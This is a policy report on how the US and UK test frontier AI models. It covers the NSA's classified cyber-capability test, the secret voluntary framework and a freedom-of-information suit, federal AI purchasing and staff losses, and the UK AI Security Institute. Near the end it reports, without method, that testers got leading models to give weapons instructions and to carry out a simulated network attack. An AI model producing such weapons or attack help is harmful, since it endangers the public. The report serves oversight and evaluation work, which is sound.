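The order's wording leaves unclear who decides whether a particular model is covered. The agencies must determine "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, and "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director. Taken literally, this means the director sets the threshold and somebody else could apply it to each model. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, reads it more broadly to mean that the director does both, and its criticism of the order depends on that reading.

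Reporting from October makes the narrow reading more plausible. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews and that the government has already used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If that means CAISI's testers do the work, NIST has a larger role in practice than on paper. But nobody has published enough to tell whether the sources meant that, the older agreements between CAISI and the companies, or a Commerce office that handles the correspondence while the NSA runs the tests.

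### Thirty days at most

A participating developer lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An Associated Press report by O'Brien described this as vetting for up to a month before public release, but the period ends when the partners get the model, which could be well before the public does.

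The review can last up to thirty days but has no minimum length, so a company that offered the NSA three days would still be taking part. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks, and that there would be gaps if major developers stayed out or if the agencies defined covered models narrowly.

The government gets access to models that count as covered, but it may need access to find out whether a model counts. The order lets developers "engage" with the government on that question while a model is still in development, but does not specify whether they hand over the model, their own test results or just a description. If the NSA has to decide from a company's own figures, it is in much the same position as the centre in the invented order, which has a published safety report but not the model.

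The test measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall below the threshold. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers, and the Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear ones, but neither has a named role in section 3, though the three lead departments may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

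Trump's order also attaches no penalty to a bad result, and it rules out reading section 3 as authority to require a licence or approval before release. The government could still use other powers, as it did with export controls on 12 June, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that episode affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer might reasonably wonder how voluntary the process is, or decide that it is safer to show the NSA a dangerous ability early than to let a competitor report it.

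The Congressional Research Service noted that the order gives the agencies no new money for this work and leaves unclear which organisation should do technical jobs such as building the test.

### The framework nobody outside may read

The three departments finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The National Cyber Director's office had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. Trump had told the departments to design the framework with developers, so the companies' involvement was proper. But it means outsiders know more about how the companies under test shaped the rules than about anything NIST contributed.

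On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump had explicitly ordered a classified test but not a classified framework, and many people expected to see the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government also withheld the testing metrics and the start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

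The next day officials went through the framework with companies at staff-level meetings. Nvidia sent staff, and participants discussed open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Uninvited companies still didn't know the rules, and allied governments didn't know whether they could become trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

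### The freedom-of-information case

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without any legal authority. That goes too far for the testing itself, since an agency needs little authority to accept a model that a company volunteers. The question of legal authority is more relevant to any control over which customers can use a model.

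The government responded quickly at first, releasing 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) published some of them and stressed that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four things: the framework, the terms for companies joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for all of this.

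On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the records it had found, despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office did have to provide an index describing the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index.

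- The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
- The only record on legal authority is a seven-page draft of the executive order itself, dated 24 May.
- The other 28 records, from 25 June to 17 September, are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model.

The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information and the privacy of its own deliberations. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no court ruling on those grounds. The national security exemption protects properly classified material, but in August the official had been explaining why the White House would not publish unclassified material. The official may have been speaking generally, or someone may have classified the document later.

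The dates of the 28 messages show that officials were clearing partners at least five weeks before they finished the framework. The first is dated the day before Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government justifies the secrecy by saying that it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. It looks as though companies were submitting their customers for approval, which is a stronger role for the government than "collaborate" suggests.

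The role of technical expertise is also unclear. A bank's suitability as a partner depends on its security and on what it would do with the model, and an NSA or NIST specialist could usefully advise on both. The index doesn't show whether one did. It doesn't mention NIST, but that proves little, because the records come from the bodies Protect Democracy sued, which were the Commerce Department's export bureau, the Treasury and two White House offices.

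Even a complete win in court would leave the most important question unanswered, because Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified test, its threshold or any model's results, and the NSA is not a defendant. On paper, the order does well on two of the four questions, because NSA experts can see a model early and examine it. Outsiders can't check whether officials act on the experts' findings.

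### The case for secrecy and for the NSA

The administration had good reason to concentrate on hacking. Models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, prompted the order, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents had broken into real companies weeks before the departments finished the framework.

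A realistic test of a model's hacking ability may need to include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or techniques that American spies still use. Publishing such a test would give attackers instructions. Even a score alone can show an attacker which available model is best at breaking into a certain kind of system. Secrecy also guards against the overfitting that Scale's Max Fenkell described.

The NSA already has the cleared staff and secure computers for classified testing, and it can compare a model's attacks with those it sees from foreign governments. NIST would have to borrow or build much of that on its testing centre's small budget.

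These arguments are strong for the test questions and some of the results, but weaker for the framework, whose seven pages presumably cover matters such as confidentiality and how long the government may keep a model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identified a tension between strengthening cyber defence and making offensive tools easier to get. A rule on who qualifies as a trusted partner is part of managing that tension, and publishing it would help a hacker very little. Publishing the partners' names is riskier, because it would show thieves where to look for the most capable models.

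Besides protecting networks, the NSA exploits flaws in other countries' systems, so a model that is good at finding such flaws is valuable to it. This gives the agency more than one reason to want early access to models and to keep what it learns to itself, though it doesn't mean its staff would misjudge them.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The main published criticism of the order's structure is Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Liu accepts that the test should stay classified but objects to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. If the test gave a dangerous model too few attempts at each task, and the model therefore scored just below the threshold, the people best placed to notice would be those who had designed the test.

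Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint some of its federally funded research centres as outside assessors, while government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, under which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them.

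The other part would give NIST the substantive task of publishing criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A regional hospital group could then see whether it qualified, and a rival that didn't qualify could see why. This part is easier to adopt because it reveals nothing about the test.

The assessors would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list, and the Pentagon sponsors the other three. An assessor might hesitate to criticise the design of its main customer's test. The energy laboratories, which Liu's list leaves out, would be slightly more independent of the NSA, although they too depend on federal funding.

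Liu concedes that another layer would take time and resources but thinks the burden manageable. If the assessors repeated every test on every model, they could use up most of the 30 days. If they checked the NSA's method once or twice a year and re-ran a sample of results, they would cause little delay and could still report to the congressional intelligence committees on whether the test measured what it should. They couldn't tell the public much, but they would still provide an outside check on the classified system.

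### The Clayton task force

In October Trump placed a different group, the Super Intelligence Force, above these arrangements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's post gives him a view across the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. None of the four comes from NIST, CISA or the Energy Department.

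The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", a much wider range than the NSA's test.

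Stan also reported that Michael would build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The reports could give the Pentagon's specialists evidence of how models fail once people are using them, which laboratory tests don't provide. But they could also stay with defence officials, so that CAISI, which studies jailbreaks, learns of them late. The four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", though the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

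The task force has concentrated on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). It also has to carry out a voluntary accord signed by six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises similar bodies in finance. An AI industry body could recruit testers at private-sector pay, but it would also move standard-setting further from both the NSA and NIST.

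Members of the administration disagree about how much testing they want. Curi described Wiles and Bessent as encouraging some oversight, and Michael as wary of anything that might slow developers. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could soon be out of date and that the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies. Dividing it could bring in more specialists, or give each agency a reason to leave frontier models to another.

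The task force's final recommendations are due in February. In November the White House fired the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on whom the task force relied. He and Clayton were to run the working group on the accord together, and his office had circulated the draft framework and held the lists of trusted partners.

### Britain's review of AI expertise in defence

The House of Commons Defence Committee's January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's ambitions for AI and what the ministry was doing. The committee thought officials too often treated AI as a novelty, and it wanted better digital infrastructure, better data and more people with the right skills. GAO made a similar complaint about the Pentagon, which had declared AI a priority without first making sure it had the staff.

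Ministers' most concrete response was to accept all the recommendations of the June 2025 Strategic Defence Review. The review called for a protected fund for defence AI and a new "digital warfighter" group, both with deadlines in 2026. UK Defence Innovation, a new body with a ring-fenced budget of £400 million, opened in July 2025.

Parliament can hold the ministry to those dates, but Congress cannot publicly hold the NSA to a threshold it may not disclose. But the British review covered how the armed forces use AI and left open whether their specialists should help judge frontier models, a job the government has given to AISI, a civilian body.

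## US agencies that buy and run AI systems

An NSA tester wants to know the worst thing a model can do. An official buying software to help process veterans' benefit claims needs to know whether it will do that job reliably, what it will cost in three years, and who owns the data if the agency changes supplier.

Contractors built or helped to build 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI systems whose origins civilian agencies disclosed, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Projects still in development are split about evenly between contractors and agency staff. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building AI themselves, or may be able to make a prototype but need a company to run it at full scale. Either way, somebody in government has to choose the companies and check their work.

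### What buyers have to know

The best evidence on this comes from the purchasing study GAO published in April 2026. Its auditors interviewed officials at the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government. They also examined 13 AI purchases made by all of these agencies except Commerce, and read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. They picked the 13 for variety, so the cases show which problems can occur but not how common they are.

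A buyer starts by writing down what the system must do, in terms specific enough to enforce. The disaster agency FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities plan how to reduce damage from natural disasters. Negotiating a new contract would have made FEMA miss key deadlines, so it used an existing one, which didn't let it require the company to test the system after the award.

Next, the buyer has to compare bids. VA officials working on Automated Decision Support, which helps assess benefit claims, struggled to choose criteria for scoring the bids because they had too little technical expertise. They told GAO they needed experts at that stage to identify the companies most able to speed up payments to veterans.

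Agencies can easily overlook data rights when they buy AI systems. FEMA bought a system that estimated damage to buildings from aerial images, but it had not obtained certain data rights when it signed the contract, so it couldn't share the results with the state and federal partners involved in disaster recovery.

An AI system can also become less reliable after an agency buys it, a problem engineers call model drift. GSA repeatedly runs leading models through a set of performance tests, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined universal tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

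An agency may reject a working system because of its cost. The Army turned down one proposal to license targeting software for its new infantry combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet.

GAO sorted these complaints into six areas: access to specialists, rights over data and intellectual property, slow contracting, requirements and contract terms, testing, and cost. Officials at all five agencies had trouble with all six. Some agreement was likely, because GAO started with the problems that most of the agencies had mentioned and then checked them with all five.

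The lack of specialists probably matters most, since it makes several of the other problems worse. Specialists help define requirements, judge proposals, set performance measures and supervise the contractor after the award. At CISA, one of the agencies in charge of the classified test of frontier models, officials buying a tool to detect unusual network activity had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts, which delayed the work.

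### Maven's early contracts

Maven is a Pentagon programme, run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that uses AI to analyse satellite and other geospatial imagery and identify potential targets for people to assess. According to agency officials, the Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capabilities as fast as possible. The team planned for companies to deliver software improvements every week, but the contracts didn't specify what a delivery had to achieve, so the team couldn't hold a company to account for a poor one.

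Maven's officials have since started giving several companies small contracts and testing what they produce before committing to a large one. They are adding performance requirements for the models before they award follow-on contracts. Computer scientists, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers now help make the main decisions, and the team has studied its past costs to estimate what the whole system will need. Data rights have been harder to sort out. The programme held a two-day meeting on the subject for lawyers, contracting staff and managers, but officials still wanted more training afterwards.

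Moving quickly at first may have been reasonable, since the department got a new capability sooner. GAO's account of the improvements comes from Maven's own officials, and GAO didn't measure whether the later contracts produced better models. But Maven does show how buyers gain expertise, because the programme bought AI repeatedly and the people writing each contract knew what had been missing from the previous one. An agency that buys one system every few years can't learn this way unless others share what they learned.

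### The lessons nobody wrote down

Most agencies don't pass on what they learn from buying AI systems. VA tried a system called SoKAT, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that staff could alert crisis responders. In January 2023 officials retired it because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. They kept no record of the lessons, even though VA has made several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

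FEMA found that its damage-assessment model struggled to tell different types of dwellings apart, and staff expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. Staff told the company about the problem but didn't document it for colleagues. FEMA then extended its work with the company for another 12 months. By February 2026, the agency had retired the system.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, told them to share tools and good practice through an online repository run by GSA. GAO found that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA itself were not ready to do so, because none of their policies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. Officials at every agency in the study said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

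GAO recommended that all four change their policies, and all four agreed. In July 2026 GAO still listed the four recommendations as open.

Some lessons would go out of date quickly. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engines of the early 2000s, when an agency could have committed itself to AltaVista just before Google took over. Advice on using AltaVista well would soon have been worthless. A contract clause that secures the right to share a system's results should stay useful for much longer, and officials told GAO that they wanted vetted clauses.

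### What the tax agency lost

GAO's March 2026 audit found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had expanded its use of AI while losing staff who understand it. For the audit, which began in April 2024, GAO compared the agency's AI inventories from 2022 to 2025 with federal rules and interviewed officials in research, IT, purchasing and personnel.

In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active uses of AI, up from 10 in its first inventory in August 2022. They included voice bots that answer taxpayers' questions, models that flag possible fraud, and tools for rewriting old computer code. The agency was still developing 77 of the 126 uses.

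The IRS research unit that does much of this work had 620 employees in January 2025. By May it had lost 63 people who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff. For some, AI was only part of the job, but most had directly designed, developed or overseen AI projects. Some retired or took the government's deferred resignation offer. The IRS put others, including experts on generative AI, on long-term leave or dismissed them because they were still on probation. It later rehired some of those it dismissed, but moved many of them to other work because the unit was short of people.

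The AI governance team, which manages the inventory and helps other units follow the rules, lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. It suspended its quality reviews, and by May 2025 it was accepting entries that gave little more than a project's name, business unit and contacts. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.

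A separate team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. The IRS later disbanded the office, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*.

About 80 per cent of the IRS's AI uses involved contracts, yet its purchasing office lost more than 40 per cent of its staff between May and June 2025. Even before that, the IRS didn't always know when it was buying AI. The officials in charge of its contract with ID.me, which verified taxpayers' identities, said they had not known that the company used AI to do it.

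The cuts could also weaken models the IRS has already built. The models used to select tax returns for audit learn from the results of past audits. With fewer auditors, the IRS will have less data for retraining these models when tax law changes. One official said the agency might stop using a model that ranked returns for audit because it might not have the staff to do the audits.

GAO took its staffing figures from interviews with the units that had lost people, and those units had an interest in stressing the damage. The IRS nonetheless agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify the AI skills it needs and plan how to fill the gaps, neither of which it had done. A personnel official said the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. A hiring freeze also stopped the agency from using its special authority to hire data scientists quickly,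 so it was relying on training its remaining staff.

### Staff losses across the government

The administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff across the federal government in 2025, according to Government Executive. That figure includes many people who never worked on AI.

These figures measure different things over different periods.

| Figure | Whom it covers | Period | Source |
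|---|---|---|---|
| 63 staff lost | People with AI duties in the IRS research unit | January to May 2025 | GAO |
| About 40% of IT staff lost | IRS | 2025 | Government Executive |
| Nearly 20,000 staff lost | Technology, data and telecommunications staff across the government | 2025 | Government Executive |
| Nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 hires | All staff at 22 major agencies | Calendar year 2025 | GAO |
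| Net fall of nearly 256,000, or over 11% | All staff at the same 22 agencies | December 2024 to January 2026 | GAO |
| 160 job listings | Full-time federal posts that explicitly require AI expertise | Start of 2025 to early 2026 | Brookings |

GAO's wider total may count some of the 63 IRS staff at a later date. The IRS unit counted people who had accepted deferred resignation when they resigned, but the government-wide statistics counted them when they formally left, so those in the unit's May figure would have appeared there only months later. About 65 per cent of the year's departures came in its second half, when people who had accepted deferred resignation formally left.

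The workforce fell by about 1 per cent at Homeland Security and by more than 45 per cent at the Education Department. Of the 22 agencies, 18 lost more than a tenth of their staff.

Agencies had been hiring more AI specialists before the cuts. Brookings found that they posted 318 technical job listings mentioning AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. President Biden's talent drive was expected to bring in about 250 people by the summer of 2024, and agencies planned to hire another 500 over the following year. Many of the new recruits would still have been on probation in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. Brookings couldn't establish how many were dismissed while on probation.

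The Trump administration's main replacement is the US Tech Force. Robles reported an intake of about 500 engineers on two-year terms. That is roughly one for every forty technology staff who left in 2025, though the comparison is rough because one good AI engineer may be worth more to an AI project than several telecommunications staff. The two-year limit is a bigger problem for purchasing. VA leaders said their contracts can take two years to award, and by then the engineer who wrote the requirements would have left.

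Job listings are an imperfect measure of hiring, because one listing can lead to several hires or none. Brookings also found recent listings for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI that didn't mention AI or technology, so a keyword search would miss them.

### The administration's reasons

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for its first four months, promised to modernise federal technology, raise productivity and eliminate waste, fraud and abuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the IRS's staff losses, FedScoop reported. The Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that ready-made commercial products would cost less than models the IRS developed or commissioned.

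GAO's audit partly supports the complaint about waste. In June 2025 the IRS had at least six AI projects for extracting data from paper tax forms, bought by five units from different companies. Two other units had each developed AI to find possible problems on the same tax form. The IRS retired two of the six paper-form projects during the administration's reassessment of IT spending.

The argument for commercial products is also reasonable, because an agency that buys them needs fewer people to build models. Staff in the IRS research unit agreed that certain commercial tools could make sense with the right controls. But the agency then depends more on people who can compare products and notice duplicates, and the IRS lost many of its purchasing and governance staff. Treasury's chief information officer had not consulted the AI governance team about his plans for new tools. The IRS also cancelled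 the contract for an AI translation tool whose users could improve its glossary of tax terms, and officials responsible for the tool said nobody had consulted them first.

Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE's staff cuts worked against the administration's goal of adopting AI. DOGE removed some of the people who had been introducing new technology, including the staff of 18F, a small digital services team at GSA. It also linked AI to job losses, which gave the remaining staff a reason to resist it.

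The argument fits the IRS evidence, but the number of AI uses agencies reported still grew sharply in 2025. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not reached deployment, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that agencies were getting more done. The lack of staff may have harmed supervision of AI more than its adoption. Agencies must describe how they test and monitor AI that affects people's rights or safety, but in 2025 some of this information was missing for more than 85 per cent of such systems already in use, though some agencies were probably bad at this before the cuts too.

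The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has argued that most of the 2025 departures were voluntary, but researchers found that many former staff felt forced to resign, according to Newhouse (2026), in *‘Exit survey’ of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization*. Whether people chose to leave matters for rebuilding the workforce, and Newhouse also reported that many of those who left were willing to return to their agencies.

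### Where the experience sits

A few large agencies have most of the civilian government's experience with AI. Five agencies accounted for more than half of all reported uses in each year from 2023 to 2025. Agencies with at least 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each in 2025, compared with five for agencies with fewer than 1,000. These figures exclude the Defense Department, which accounts for most federal AI spending. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, put the potential value of federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion in 2026, about $90 billion of it at Defense. Potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every contract option, so actual spending may be far lower.

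Chief AI officers are supposed to spread this experience. President Biden's administration set up a council of them in 2024, and Trump's kept it. Denford and colleagues compared the 17 members they identified under Biden with the nine they identified under Trump. They found that the council's focus has shifted from common rules and managing risk to getting systems into use. More of its members now come from cybersecurity, data and IT operations.

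They also report that 89 per cent of Trump's members came from government jobs, compared with 19 per cent of Biden's, and conclude that the earlier council was better at bringing in ideas and the current one at applying them. That conclusion is shaky because they classified Biden's members by the job each held before joining the council but Trump's by their current job, which is nearly always in government for a serving federal official. Both lists also include the secretary of state at the time, who probably spent little time judging bids.

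Greg Barbaccia, a member of the current council, was both federal chief information officer and chief AI officer, according to an OMB spokesperson (quoted in DiMolfetta, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*, 2026). By the end of July he was planning to return to Palantir, a data company with Defense Department contracts (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, 2026).

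His return to a former employer fits a wider pattern. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. If so, few are likely to take what they learned about buying AI into a new career in frontier AI policy.

### Whether buyers' knowledge reaches frontier AI policy

Several channels connect AI buyers with one another. GSA holds monthly meetings for agency staff on buying and using AI, and its repository is supposed to hold model contract clauses and lessons. The chief AI officers' council brings together senior officials. All three help agencies use AI, but none has a formal role in deciding whether a company may release a model or who may have access to it. Trump's June order on frontier models does not include anyone from GSA or the council among the officials the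 lead departments must consult.

CAISI could connect the government's AI testers and buyers. GAO counted CAISI's work among federal efforts to improve AI purchasing because CAISI plans to evaluate commercial systems with other agencies and develop methods they can use. But this mainly passes knowledge from testers to buyers. GAO doesn't describe any arrangement for a VA or FEMA official to tell CAISI how a model behaved on real files.

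The Treasury has staff who run AI systems and staff who work on AI policy. It oversees the IRS and shares responsibility for the classified test of frontier models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent weighed in on the order against Anthropic. Treasury officials could easily have asked the IRS's AI staff what they had learned about supervising commercial AI, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

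Scott Kupor runs OPM, which leads the Tech Force, and also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. He is well placed to tell that task force how hard it is for agencies to recruit AI specialists, but that doesn't mean he knows how the systems they buy perform.

Policy has moved more easily in the other direction, from the White House and the Pentagon into contracts. In a July 2025 order, Trump threatened to withhold federal business from models with "ideological biases or social agendas". After a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Brookings. In both cases officials used the government's buying power to pressure developers, which they could do without knowing how well the models worked.

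Federal buyers could have helped inform the officials who acted against Anthropic in June 2026. GSA had made a government-wide agreement with the company in August 2025, so it was a natural place to ask which agencies would lose a tool and how soon they could replace it. Buyers could have estimated some of the disruption from the shutdown, though they couldn't have told Lutnick whether the models were dangerous. Politico's list of the officials who weighed in on the order included nobody from GSA.

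Of the report's four questions, agencies that buy AI systems do best on access. They can watch a model perform real tasks for months, although usually only after its release and through whatever interface the company provides. Nobody appears to have asked for their advice in time, and no published decision on frontier AI responds to their findings. Their advice would also be hard for outsiders to check, because much of what they know was never written down.

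### GAO's own expertise

Congress learned most of this from GAO, whose auditors have some technical help. The director of GAO's science and technology assessment team co-led the purchasing study with a director who specialises in contracts. GAO also published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. It used the framework to argue that the IRS should list two coding tools separately in its inventory because the tools worked independently and had different risks and benefits, but IRS officials disagreed.

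But GAO did not test an AI system in either audit. Its staff read contracts, checked inventories for errors and interviewed officials. These methods work well for finding out whether an agency has enough specialists or follows its own rules, but they can't establish whether a fraud model is accurate or whether a government laboratory has underestimated a frontier model's hacking ability.

The audits were also slow. The purchasing study took 18 months and the IRS audit nearly two years, and the IRS staffing figures were about ten months old when GAO published them. Such delays matter more for frontier models, which companies replace within months, than for a tax system that stays in use for years.

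GAO could still provide some of the outside checking that classified tests lack. Secrecy need not prevent this, since GAO reviewed a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities to choose the military cases for its purchasing study. It could tell Congress whether the NSA followed its own testing procedure and whether officials received the results before they acted. To judge the test itself, GAO would need people who have run such tests, and they are as expensive for GAO as for CAISI. GAO has pressed the Pentagon and the IRS to work out which AI skills they need, but neither of its 2026 audits gives the number of AI specialists on GAO's own staff.

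## The UK AI Security Institute and the civil service around it

The British government also had to pay for scarce experts in testing frontier AI models when it created AISI in 2023. It exempted the new body from normal civil service pay scales and recruited from the companies that make the models.

AISI's staff test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and pass their findings to ministers, officials and the developers. They can't order a company to change or delay a model, so their effect on policy depends on whether people with power act on what they find.

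### A start-up inside a ministry

The government set up the institute because it thought officials knew too little about AI to make good rules for it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments could develop effective policy only if they could "understand the technology better than they do today". AISI became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

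In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He stressed that its staff were scientists who did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The shift was smaller than it sounded, since AISI still lists influence on people's views among its research areas and its researchers have published a study in *Science* of how persuasive conversational AI can be.

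AISI pays above the civil service pay scales by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary base salary. AISI's summer 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* gives the full scale.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
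| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up about two-fifths to half of the total at every level. It doesn't count towards the employer's pension contribution, so the state pays less for a £145,000 engineer than it would for an official with that base salary. According to the advert, the job falls outside the civil service's pay framework for digital staff because it requires so much technical knowledge of frontier AI. Eligibility rules, as well as pay, make hiring harder. Recruits for this post need security clearance and should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, which rules out many people now working in San Francisco.

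The institute recruits from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, May 2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, used to run OpenAI's governance team. In Washington, Collin Burns left his post as head of CAISI after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. At the institute, by contrast, experience at a frontier developer is close to a job requirement. That brings in people who know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be, but it also means some of them are examining their former employers' products.

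AISI also needs access to models, which it gets through voluntary agreements with the major developers. It says these agreements give it access before release and a privileged view of how the companies develop their systems. Its other assets include priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and Inspect, a free testing platform that other testers also use.

### Budget, staff and results

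AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, Pinsent Masons reported. In October 2026 the current chancellor, John Healey, promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury didn't say what period the new money covers, so it can't be added to the annual £66 million.

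The department's annual report for the year to March 2026 recorded that AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT (2026)). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described a team of over a hundred experts. The Star reported roughly 100 employees overall, but AISI lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its technical staff, so the true total is probably higher.

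A hundred technical staff on the top rate of £145,000 would cost about £17 million a year with pension contributions, only roughly a quarter of AISI's £66 million budget. The rest can pay for non-technical staff, computing, contractors and research grants, of which AISI is awarding more than £15 million. Pay allowances alone would not be enough to copy AISI elsewhere, because its testers also need plenty of money to run large tests.

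The testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, The Star reported. They got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 they found that an early version of Claude Mythos was the first model to complete their 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success.

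AISI has compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading closed models on hacking tasks. This work bears on policy more directly than tests of single models do. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A minister who restricts a closed model could use this gap to estimate how long the restriction would be useful before attackers could download an equally capable model.

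### Routes to ministers

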